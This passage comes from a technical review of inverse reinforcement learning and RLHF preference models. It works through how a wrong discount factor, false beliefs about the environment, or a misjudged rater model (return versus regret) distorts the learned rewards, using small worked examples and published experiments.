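On the slippery floor, steering right has an expected reward of 1 under both $R_1$ and $R_2$, since $(-1+2+2)/3 = 1$. Steering left has an expected reward of −1, and steering up or down has 0, so a person behaves the same way with either reward. On the dry floor, diagonal moves never happen, so a person with $R_1$ would go right and a person with $R_2$ would go left.

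If the person acts on the slippery floor but the learner believes it is dry, the learner sees the person steer right and assigns that move a reward of 1. The learner considers diagonal moves impossible, so the data don't constrain the rewards it assigns to them. If it happens to assign −2 to both diagonal moves to the right, steering right on the real floor will have an expected reward of −1.

When the error in the probabilities is smaller, the rewards must again be larger. If each diagonal slip has a probability of only 1%, $R_2$ can still match $R_1$ on the slippery floor, but its diagonal moves must be worth 99 and −99.

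Skalse and Abate show that combinations of shaping and redistribution remain possible even when rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on where the action leads. Suppose the step into $s_1$ works 90% of the time and otherwise ends the task, but the learner assumes it always works. At a discount of 0.8, adding $0.8\,\Phi(s_1)$ for attempting the step and subtracting $\Phi(s_1)$ for leaving $s_1$ would cancel out if the learner were right. In reality the subtraction happens only 90% of the time, which leaves an average surplus of $0.08\,\Phi(s_1)$ for attempting the step.

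### Bounds and experiments that point the other way

Hong and colleagues come to a much more hopeful conclusion about the same two errors. Their general bound on the reward error depends on the KL divergence between the person's policy and the model's. For a maximum causal entropy person with the wrong discount, they bound this divergence by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_H)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\gamma_H-\gamma^*|,$$

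where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $\gamma_H$ the learner's discount and $\gamma^*$ the person's. For false beliefs about the environment, the bound is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $\Delta_P$ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities of the next state. Both proofs add up how much the error can change the soft Q-values at each step, which is why the bounds grow so quickly as the discount approaches 1.

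The bounds are too loose to be useful as numbers. Hong and colleagues' gridworlds have five actions, a reward of 3 for the goal and a discount of 0.98. For a person who discounts at 0.9, these values bound the divergence at 1,200, but the unknown parameter lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error cannot exceed 9.

The experiments are better evidence. Each gridworld is 8 by 4 cells, with walls, lava, a distant goal and a nearer waypoint. Reaching the goal earns an unknown reward $\theta$, whose true value is 3. The waypoint earns 1 and lava earns nothing, and an agent that reaches either is stuck there. Moves slip in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Hong and colleagues computed exactly how often simulated people visit each state, so the results contain no sampling error. The learner always assumed the true discount and slip rate.

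Myopic people settled for the waypoint too often. People who underestimated the slip rate headed for the goal even when the waypoint was close and safe to reach. In three gridworlds with different waypoint positions, the error in $\theta$ grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences came with small errors. In one gridworld, both the error in $\theta$ and the divergence rose faster with the error in the slip rate than in the other two. How much a false belief changes behaviour therefore predicts the error in $\theta$ better than the size of the false belief does.

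### Why the two results are compatible

Skalse and Abate let every transition have its own reward, of any size, and analyze the worst case. In the gridworlds, the learner is given the whole reward except for one number. The waypoint's reward is fixed at 1, which sets the scale, and the learner cannot move reward from one step to another.

In the three-state example, suppose the learner knows that the direct route earns 0.9 and that entering $s_1$ earns 0, and has to infer only the reward for leaving $s_1$, which is truly 1. The person still discounts at 0.8.

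| Discount the learner assumes | If all rewards are free, the order at 0.8 reverses when $x$ is | Inferred reward for leaving $s_1$, if it is the only unknown | Resulting value of the detour at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | above 1 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| 0.79 | above 10 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.81 | below −10 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | below −0.67 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

With one unknown, the inferred reward is $0.8/\gamma_H$, so a 1% error in the discount gives an error of about 1% in the reward. The inferred reward keeps the routes in the same order unless the learner assumes a discount below about 0.71. But if the person's impatience is a mistake and the right discount is 0.95, restricting the reward to one unknown does not fix the error. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.95 values the detour at 0.80 and goes straight, whereas under the true reward and the same discount, the detour is worth 0.95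 and is the better route.

Skalse and Abate note that their negative result for the discount can vanish if only one transition has a nonzero reward, because the discount then no longer affects which policies are optimal. That is true when nothing is random, but with randomness the discount can still affect which policy is optimal. Suppose a prize is the only reward. A gamble gives the person a 50% chance of collecting it after one step of delay, while a safe plan always collects it after three. The gamble is worth $0.5\gamma$ times the prize and the safe plan $\gamma^3$ times the prize. The safe plan is slightly better at a discount of 0.72, and the gamble is slightly better at 0.70.

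A person who discounts at 0.72 therefore takes the safe plan more often. To a learner that assumes 0.70, the prize seems to be worth less under the safe plan, so it infers that the prize is a punishment about 1.9 times as large as the true reward. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' theorem. At 0.70 the two plans are worth almost the same, so the predicted choices barely depend on the size of the prize, the curvature $c$ is tiny and the bound allows a very large error. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, $\theta$ has to be at least 1, so its sign can't change.

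The optimistic result therefore holds only if the reward has few unknowns, the person's choices respond clearly to each of them, and the person either has a discount we are willing to adopt or is only slightly short-sighted. A neural network that can assign any reward to any transition lacks this protection unless its training happens to favour suitable rewards.

### Comparisons depend on where clips start and how long they are

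Learners that use comparisons usually assume that people do not discount within a clip. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a way to train on segment preferences without fitting a reward, states that most existing work assumes undiscounted return. Knox and colleagues set the learner's discount to 1 in most of their article and give discounted versions of their models in an appendix. The consequences of a wrong discount described below are derived from the logistic model and are not published theorems.

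If people compare whole trajectories from a single starting state, a wrong discount does the same harm as with demonstrations. In the three-state example, the learner can tell only that the direct route is better by 0.1, and $x$ is as unconstrained as before. More generally, such comparisons leave potential shaping undetermined, according to Skalse and colleagues. This shaping is harmless at the discount the learner assumes but not at others.

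Clips that start in the middle of a task remove much of this freedom. Suppose people compare two-step clips that can start anywhere, and the learner assigns a reward of 0 to staying in $s_2$. One clip shows someone leave $s_1$ and then stay in $s_2$. Its only reward comes at the first step, which is not discounted, so the learner correctly infers a reward of 1 for leaving $s_1$. From the clip of the full detour, the learner then infers a reward of $0.8 - 0.95 = -0.15$ for entering $s_1$, instead of 0. This error is the same size as the error in the discount, and it can no longer be arbitrarily large.

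Comparisons of one-step clips don't involve a discount. The log-odds of preferring one clip to another are $\beta$ times the difference in their rewards, so the learner infers every reward correctly and can plan with any discount. The table compares the three cases for a person who discounts at 0.8 and a learner that assumes 0.95.

| Data | Into $s_1$ | Out of $s_1$ | Better route at 0.8 | Better route at 0.95 |
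|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | direct | detour |
| Demonstrations, or whole trajectories from $s_0$ | $0.8-0.95x$ | $x$ | direct only if $x$ is above −0.67 | direct |
| Two-step clips from any state | −0.15 | 1 | direct | direct |
| One-step clips | 0 | 1 | direct | detour |

Only the one-step clips give the right answer at both discounts. Unlike demonstrations, they can separate what the person values from how impatient the person is.

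The error grows quickly with clip length. Suppose people discount at 0.99 per step, the learner assumes no discount, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The learner can then misjudge the return by at most 0.44 for a ten-step clip and 37 for a hundred-step clip. The short clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their raters therefore limit the error, as long as people discount little over the length of a clip.

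Comparisons can also reveal that the assumed discount is wrong. Suppose a person can wait any number of steps before collecting a reward of 1, and waiting earns nothing. At a discount of 0.8, collecting the reward after 0, 1 or 2 steps is worth 1, 0.8 or 0.64. With $\beta = 10$, the log-odds of preferring no delay to one step are 2, and the log-odds of preferring one step to two are 1.6. Their ratio equals the discount, even if each step of waiting has some unknown reward or cost. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.95 would predict a ratio of 0.95 and could detect the mismatch. Demonstrations in the same task don't reveal the error, because the person is in the same state after each wait. A Boltzmann person therefore waits with the same probability each time, and for any assumed discount, some reward produces that probability.

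*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a trade-off in clip length. Full trajectories make it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit, but people's answers about short segments match the return model less well. People may consider what would happen after a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people who judge a clip by its "bootstrapped return", the rewards shown plus the value of the last state. Such a person finds a one-step clip that ends in $s_1$ attractive because of what comes next, and how attractive they find it depends on their discount.

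A learner that assumes bootstrapped return models people as judging a partial trajectory by the rewards shown plus a value for its last state. This model also covers people who judge only by the rewards shown, because the learner can set the last state's value to zero. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* uses this to show that the learner still recovers the right preferences from such people.

### Judging what happened and judging what will probably happen

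Comparisons of finished clips have a clearer advantage over demonstrations when the error concerns the environment. The return of a recorded trajectory depends only on the transitions in it, so the transition function does not appear in the logistic formula. The learner can therefore infer the right rewards even if it is wrong about how the environment works. The rater can be wrong about this too, because they see what happened and don't need to predict it. Planning still requires a model of the environment, but engineers can correct that model later without inferring the reward again.

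On the slippery floor, a person with reward $R_1$ and a person with $R_2$ steer identically, but the first would say that moving straight right is better than moving straight left, and the second would say the opposite. Comparing short clips therefore resolves the ambiguity that makes demonstrations fail, but only for movements that appear in the clips. Someone who collects clips on the dry floor will never record a diagonal move, so they can't learn from the answers how to behave on the slippery floor.

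Comparisons no longer protect the learner from the rater's wrong beliefs if people compare plans instead of outcomes. A person asked whether it is better to steer right or left has to average over the places they expect they might end up. On the slippery floor, they would give the same answer under $R_1$ as under $R_2$, and their beliefs about how slippery it is would affect how strongly they prefer that answer. The same happens when people judge an unfinished clip by what they expect to follow.

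### When no single discount fits

So far, we have assumed that the person discounts by a fixed factor per step. A large body of behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, examine what we can infer from demonstrations by people who discount this way.

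In their example, a person can go home, for a reward of 0, or buy a gym membership, for a reward of $-1$. A member can still go home, or can exercise, for a reward of $-16$ followed by a reward of 30. With $k = 1$, the full plan looks worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising looks worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better. The preference has reversed although the rewards have not changed, which can happen under every kind of discounting except exponential.

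If such a person is resolute, they stick to the original plan and exercise. A naive person buys the membership expecting to use it, then goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never buys the membership. Skalse and Abate build a noisy, Boltzmann-like version of each type.

Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment where tasks always end, behaviour under one discount function leaves the reward too ambiguous to work out the right behaviour under another, unless the two functions give the same weight to a reward one step away. A hyperbolic person with $k = 0.25$ and an exponential planner with a discount factor of 0.8 give it the same weight. For such pairs, another theorem shows that the ambiguity still matters in some environments, provided the two discount functions differ within the longest possible task. These theorems assume that the learner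 models the person correctly, and they leave the effect of assuming the wrong discount function to future work.

The gym example shows how bad the effect can be. Suppose a noisy naive person with $\beta = 1$ buys the membership 73% of the time and, having bought it, exercises 27% of the time. The learner knows $\beta$ and that going home earns 0, but it assumes exponential discounting. It infers that exercising and its benefits are together worth −1, so a member's best option is to go home, for 0. The learner can then explain the purchases only by concluding that buying a membership is enjoyable in itself, with a reward of +1, when the true reward is −1. It reaches this conclusion whatever exponential discount it assumes. From a sophisticated person, the same learner would correctly infer that the membership costs 1, but it would still conclude that going to the gym isn't worthwhile.

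Comparisons would reveal the mistake. When judging whole plans from the start, the person prefers buying a membership and exercising to buying one and going home, but when judging clips that start at the gym, they prefer going home. Under exponential discounting, both answers must favour the same option, so no reward can explain them. If the person judged each step alone, one-step clips would recover the correct rewards of −1, −16 and 30. The learner would still have to decide whether to plan according to the person's preference when buying the membership or their preference once at the gym.

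## When people judge decisions and the learner assumes they judge outcomes

The return model assumes that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in them. Suppose a player on a grid has to reach a goal, and every step has a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a return of −2, so the return model predicts an even split, although most people would surely prefer to see the player approach the goal. Knox and colleagues use a pair like this to argue that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are.

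### Regret and change in expected return

The regret of a segment is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The regret model puts this into the usual logistic formula, so people tend to prefer the segment with less regret:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)]\big)}.$$

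Walking towards the goal has no regret. Walking away wastes two steps and takes two more to undo, so its regret is 4 without discounting. With $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that 98% of people prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

In the three-state example with a discount of 0.8, the two models score one-step clips as follows.

| One-step clip | Return | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, $s_0$ to $s_2$ | 0.9 | 0 |
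| Into $s_1$ | 0 | −0.1 |
| Out of $s_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Staying in $s_2$ | 0 | 0 |

Someone who judges by return is indifferent between entering $s_1$ and staying in $s_2$, but someone who judges by regret with $\beta = 10$ prefers staying 73% of the time, because entering $s_1$ is a slight mistake.

When outcomes are random, good decisions can turn out badly, so it matters whether people give credit for luck. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, therefore distinguish regret from the change in expected return, which is the return of a segment plus the optimal value of its last state, minus the optimal value of its first state. Suppose a bet wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it pays nothing. Betting is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the right decision.

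| Clip | Return | Change in expected return | Negative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet and win | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Bet and lose | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Decline | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A person who judges by regret prefers losing the bet to declining it. Under the other two models, the person ranks the clips by how they turned out. When nothing is random, judging by regret and judging by change in expected return always lead to the same preferences.

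### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the return and regret models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They taught each person a game in which a van crosses a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks have small costs or rewards. The instructions gave these amounts, so the experimenters knew the true reward and only had to find out how people's comparisons depended on it. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

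They scored each model by its average log loss on answers not used for fitting. A coin flip scores 0.69, the return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. These scores mean that the typical probability given to a person's actual answer was 50%, 54% and 57%. Neither model predicts people well, although part of the loss comes from "same" answers, on which no model can score below 0.69.

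A more direct test used only pairs of clips with the same difference in return. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (rank correlations of about 0.3), which wouldn't be expected if they judged by return alone. The game has no randomness, so these data can't show whether people judge by regret or by change in expected return.

The regret model also led to better rewards when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, it produced near-optimal driving more often than the return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs to help the return model, each with one clip in which the task ended early. Without those pairs, the return model's learned rewards led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

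They also prove that regret-based answers, given unlimited data, always identify the optimal policies. A segment has zero regret, the lowest possible, only if every decision in it is optimal, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof assumes only that people prefer lower regret more than half the time, so it covers people who never err. Return-based answers have no such guarantee. If the bet paid 9 instead of 11, declining would be right, but an error-free person who judged by return would still rank winning above declining and declining above losing. Someone who judged by regret would switch to preferring the segment that declines.

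Under the return model, comparisons of one-step clips do not reveal the person's discount factor, and Knox and colleagues count this as another failure of the model. It is a drawback only if we want to learn the discount factor from the person's answers instead of choosing it ourselves.

### Why the mistake is often mild

Suppose people answer by regret but the learner assumes they answer by return. The learner fits a number to each step so that the sums explain people's answers. The sums of the optimal advantages explain the answers, so the learner mistakes the advantages for rewards.

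Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, prove that treating the optimal advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and no action has a positive one. A policy's total reward is therefore at most zero, and it is zero exactly when the policy always takes a best action.

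If nothing is random, the whole policy ordering survives too, as the analysis of short segments found. Each optimal advantage is then the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Summing along a segment of $n$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\big] = G(\sigma) + \gamma^n V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0).$$

The bracket on the left is the true reward with potential shaping, using $V^*$ as the potential.

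In the three-state example, $V^*(s_0) = 0.9$ and $V^*(s_1) = 1$, so the learned rewards are:

- $0 + 0.8 \times 1 - 0.9 = -0.1$ for entering $s_1$;
- $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ for leaving $s_1$;
- $0.9 + 0 - 0.9 = 0$ for the direct route.

The detour now appears to be worth −0.1 and the direct route 0. The direct route is still better by 0.1, as it is under the true reward.

The shaping can even speed up learning. In 100 random gridworlds, Knox and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. The agents learned faster from the true advantages, and from advantages estimated from comparisons, than from the true reward. An advantage shows immediately whether a move was a mistake, whereas the effects of a mistake may not appear in the true reward until many steps later.

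However, like advantages inferred from demonstrations, the learned rewards incorporate the person's discount. They favour the direct route even at a discount factor of 0.95, where the detour is actually better.

When outcomes are random, rewards learned from regret also depend on the odds during training. Suppose the chance of winning the bet falls from 50% to 10% after the rewards are learned. The rewards learned from regret are still 0 for betting and −0.5 for declining, so the agent bets and loses 7.9 on average. If people had judged by change in expected return, the learned reward would be 10.5 for winning and −10.5 for losing. Betting would be worth −8.4 on average, so the agent would decline.

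### How a constant can reverse the result

The learner can make this mistake safely only if it gets the zero point right, which clips of equal length leave open. If the learner adds $c$ to each step before the task ends, the direct route is worth $c$ and the detour is worth

$$-0.1 + c + 0.8c.$$

The detour appears to be worth more than the direct route if $c$ is above 0.125. With $c = 0.2$, for example, the detour appears to be worth 0.26 and the direct route 0.2.

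The threshold is the same for the true reward, so the problem would be just as bad if people did judge by return.

Knox and colleagues suggest showing clips that continue after the task has ended, with a known reward of zero for the extra steps. In the three-state example, people who judge by regret choose the direct route as often as staying in $s_2$, so the learner has to set the reward for the direct route to zero too. Across 30 gridworlds, adding such steps moved the highest learned value in each state much closer to zero, though not all the way.

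The remaining error can make an agent stop too early or never stop. Without discounting, an agent will repeat a loop forever if the loop's total reward is positive, and will try to finish if every loop's total is negative. Knox and colleagues compared agents that planned using the learned values as rewards with agents that took the highest-valued action in each state. The two did equally well in all but 75 of 1,080 runs in tiny gridworlds. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total reward, together with whether the task was really worth finishing, correctly predicted which agent did better. This explains the failures, but nobody has worked out how to predict the sign in advance.

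### Reading judgements of outcomes as judgements of decisions

Taking the highest-valued action avoids the problem of the constant, because adding a constant to every action's value in a state doesn't change which action has the highest value. It also makes planning unnecessary. Knox and colleagues point out that this is the better method if people judge by regret.

Always taking the action with the highest learned value goes wrong if people judge by return. The values that fit their answers are then ordinary rewards, so the agent ignores everything that comes later. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of only 0.5, so that the detour, still worth 0.8, is better. The agent compares 0.5 for going straight with 0 for entering $s_1$ and goes straight. Longer clips don't help, because the true rewards also fit people's answers about them.

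A more careful learner could require the best action in every state to have a value of zero, as it does in any true advantage function. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* gives an example in which this also fails. An agent in a good state can stay there for a slightly negative reward or move for zero reward to a bad state, where every action has a reward of −1. The paper shows that a learner trained on one-step comparisons by people who judge by return will conclude that moving is better.

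A careful learner can at least detect that its model of people is wrong. In the three-state example, leaving $s_1$ and staying in $s_2$ are the only actions available in their states, so both have zero regret. People who judged by regret would therefore choose each half the time, but people who judge by return strongly prefer leaving $s_1$.

One of the two mistakes is therefore worse than the other. A learner that plans with the fitted values as rewards does well whether people judge by return or by regret, provided it gets the constant right, whereas a learner that skips planning does well only if people judge by regret.

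Developers usually train a language model to maximise the learned score of each response, without counting how the response affects later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to a discount factor of zero, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because the training is then short-sighted. If raters judge by regret, the score is an advantage, and maximising it at each turn is optimal for the whole conversation.

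Their evidence about people comes from the delivery game, however, not from raters of language models. A rater who prefers a quick answer over a clarifying question may be judging only the current turn. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that raters do look ahead and compare a response with what the model could have done instead, and it builds a training method similar to DPO on that assumption.

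Learning a reward under the regret model also takes a lot of computation, because the optimal values change whenever the learner adjusts the reward. For the delivery game, Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a set of policies computed in advance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* assumes regret in one of its proofs but simulates people's answers with return, because regret was intractable to compute in its test environments.

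### The same information as demonstrations

If people judge by regret, comparisons lose some of the advantages they had over demonstrations. Suppose someone compares two actions, $a$ and $b$, in the same state. The value of the state cancels, so the log-odds of preferring $a$ are

$$\beta\,[A^*(s,a)-A^*(s,b)] = \beta\,[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)].$$

A Boltzmann demonstrator has exactly the same log-odds of taking $a$ instead of $b$.

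Comparing steps in different states adds no information beyond what demonstrations provide. The demonstrator's action probabilities already determine every optimal advantage, up to the factor $\beta$, because the best action in each state must have an advantage of zero. With unlimited data, one could therefore derive either dataset from the other. Comparisons still help when data are limited, because an experimenter can ask about actions that a demonstrator would almost never take.

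One-step comparisons by regret are therefore as sensitive as demonstrations to a wrong discount or wrong beliefs about the environment. Someone who judges by regret, unlike someone who judges by return, uses a discount and beliefs about the environment to judge each step. This is consistent with the identifiability theorem, which allows for an unknown discount but guarantees the right optimal policies only if the learner plans with the discount it inferred along with the reward.

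*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows how a person's false belief can mislead a learner. The person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that the left edge of a grid connects to the right edge, which is closer to the treasure, so they approve of moving left. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct infers that moving left is rewarding in itself, and the robot keeps pushing against the wall.

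One remedy is to choose pairs of clips that end in the same state. Anyone who judges by return plus the value of the last state then adds the same value to both clips, so their beliefs about what happens next don't affect the comparison. If the clips also have the same length and starting state, return and change in expected return give identical answers, so the learner doesn't need to know which one people use. In simulations on a 5 by 5 grid, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* found that pairs with a common last state sped up learning, most of all when the values of the states were large compared with the rewards.

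### How well people expect the agent to act

Regret compares a decision with optimal behaviour, but people may not expect the agent to act optimally. A short road along a cliff, for example, is a good choice only for a skilled driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge decisions by their advantages under the policy they imagine the agent will follow. *SP3O* places its preference model between return and regret for a similar reason, because the model does not require people to know what optimal behaviour looks like.

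To test whether such beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both cars in a pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. The analysis covered 46 people in each group, after attention checks removed many of the 259 recruits. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Cliff's delta was 0.31, meaning that in random pairings of one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crashes would give the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. The control group did not differ significantly from either.

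A learner that plans can do better under such beliefs than one that takes the highest-valued action in each state. Suppose the direct route is worth 0.7, and $s_1$ has two exits, worth 1 and 0.2. The best plan is the detour through the better exit, worth 0.8. But the person imagines that the agent normally goes straight, and would pick the worse exit if it reached $s_1$. Under this imagined policy, the advantages are 0 for going straight, −0.54 for entering $s_1$, 0.8 for the better exit and 0 for the worse one. An agent that takes the highest-valued action in each state goes straight. An agent that plans with these advantages as rewards values the best detour at $-0.54 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.1$ and takes it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proves more generally that the advantages of any policy, used as rewards, rank all policies correctly, as long as the person evaluates that policy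 correctly.

Dandekar and colleagues studied a method that fits a policy directly to comparisons, without a planning step. In a gridworld with cliffs, they varied how many of the agent's moves were random and how many the simulated raters assumed were random. When half of the moves were random, the agent's average return was −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who assumed perfect control. Underrating a capable agent reduced the return much more. A fully reliable agent averaged 7.92 with raters who assumed perfect control, but only 1.71 with raters who assumed that 30% of its moves were random. When 10% of the moves were random, however, the agent did better with raters who assumed perfect control than with raters who knew the true figure.

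### Teaching people to answer by the assumed model

An experimenter can try to get people to follow the model instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in several experiments, mostly with the delivery game. They showed people each clip's return or regret, trained them to work it out themselves, or only changed the wording of the question. The table gives the share of answers that match an error-free version of the target model.

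| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Group with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number on screen | Return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the number on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
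| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, people's answers matched regret better than return, which supports the 2022 finding. This preference also left less room to move people towards regret. People trained to use regret rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3 out of 7, while those trained to use return rated theirs at 4.2.

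Showing people the numbers had a large effect, but doing so requires knowing the true reward, so the result only shows that people can follow either model. Training and rewording are practical. Training people to judge by return worked even when they moved to a game with different rewards. Training them to judge by regret did not carry over, perhaps because the calculation is tiring. People trained on regret found it harder to focus and felt less able to work out the regret.

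A later version of the study added a game with random teleports, where regret and change in expected return differ. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return. It raised agreement with that model only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which was not a significant increase.

The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and the significance tests compared individual answers instead of people. Comprehension checks removed 9 of 19 people each from the group trained on return and the control group, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

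Getting people to follow the learner's model usually improved the learned reward, with one exception. When people trained on return compared mostly random three-step clips, a learner that correctly assumed they judged by return often failed to find a good reward. The same learner did well with answers from people trained on regret, although its model of them was wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the return-based data had too few clips that ended early to determine the constant. They added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, and used the return model to generate the answers by computer. The return learner then found near-optimal rewards more often from every group's data.

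## Assuming optimal behaviour, and other systematic mistakes

Regret compares a person's decisions with optimal ones. The oldest human model for demonstrations assumes that people make only optimal decisions, and Skalse and Abate prove that this model is not robust to any misspecification.

A model that assumes optimal behaviour can't recover the right policy ordering even when it is correct, because optimal behaviour doesn't show how the worse options compare. When correct, it can recover the right optimal policies, provided the person takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so that any action they never take must be worse. (Without this condition, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour.) But by the central lemma, a model that succeeds when it is correct tolerates an error only if some harmless change to the reward alters its predictions. Here a change is harmless only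 if it keeps the same actions optimal. The model predicts only which actions are optimal, so no harmless change alters its predictions, and it tolerates no error.

In the example with two routes, a Boltzmann person with $\beta = 50$ takes the detour less than once in a hundred times. With unlimited data, the learner still sees both routes, so it concludes that both are optimal and that the detour is worth 0.9. This reward ranks all policies equally, and its STARC distance from the true reward is 0.5. The learner would reach the same conclusion if the person took the detour half the time.

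A learner that assumes optimal behaviour also can't detect from the person's actions that the assumption is wrong, because some reward always fits them perfectly. For example, a reward of 0 for every action the person ever takes and −1 for every other action makes exactly the observed actions optimal. A Boltzmann learner handles random slips much better, because it only requires the best action to be the most frequent one. But many human errors are systematic and push people towards the same wrong action every time.

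### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated such people by changing the standard recipe for planning, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Each bias changes one part of the formula.

| Bias | What changes |
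|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | A weighted average over actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The person thinks likely outcomes are even likelier |
| Optimism or pessimism | The person overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses count for less than their size, and losses can weigh more than gains |
| Extremal | The best moment matters more than the sum of rewards |
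| Short-sighted discount | $\gamma$ is too low |
| Short planning horizon | The person looks only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Delay matters a lot at first and less later |

They tested these people in 20 random environments with ten states each, in a small gridworld with holes in the ice, and in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. In the random environments, the learner had to identify the true reward from 64 candidates. The score was the log loss, which is low when the learner gives the true reward a high probability.

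A learner that modelled the person as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$ did far worse than one that knew the person's bias, and in some cases it would have done better if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. The three-state example shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner thinks leaving $s_1$ is equally likely to earn 0.5 or 2, and the truth is 2. The detour is then worth 1.6, but the person looks only one step ahead, sees 0.9 for going straight and 0 for the detour, and goes straight. Under the Boltzmann model, the chance of going straight is 99.3% if leaving $s_1$ earns 0.5 and 0.09% if it earns 2. After a single demonstration, the learner's probability for the true reward drops from 50% to 0.09%. A learner that knew the person's horizon would have stayed at 50%, because this person goes straight in either case.

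A known bias can also make demonstrations more informative. In one gridworld example, an optimal person walks around a hole to a distant reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so a learner that models the short horizon can distinguish the two cases.

The driving task had four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the learner typically assigned the true reward a probability of 25%, the same as chance. For drivers who planned three steps ahead, it typically assigned 50%. Their rewards were easier to infer partly because they left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, which few people would want a demonstrator to do.

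In the random environments, every bias except prospect bias had some strength at which it led to better inference than full rationality. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each bias before running their significance test, so the result shows that biases can improve inference, but not that people's actual biases do.

The learner often didn't need to know the bias exactly. Assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength usually beat assuming the person was Boltzmann-rational, and so did mistaking a short horizon for a low discount factor. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about wrong discount factors, because, like Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, the random environments had few unknown rewards (three, with four possible values each).

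### Inferring rewards when every demonstrator falls short

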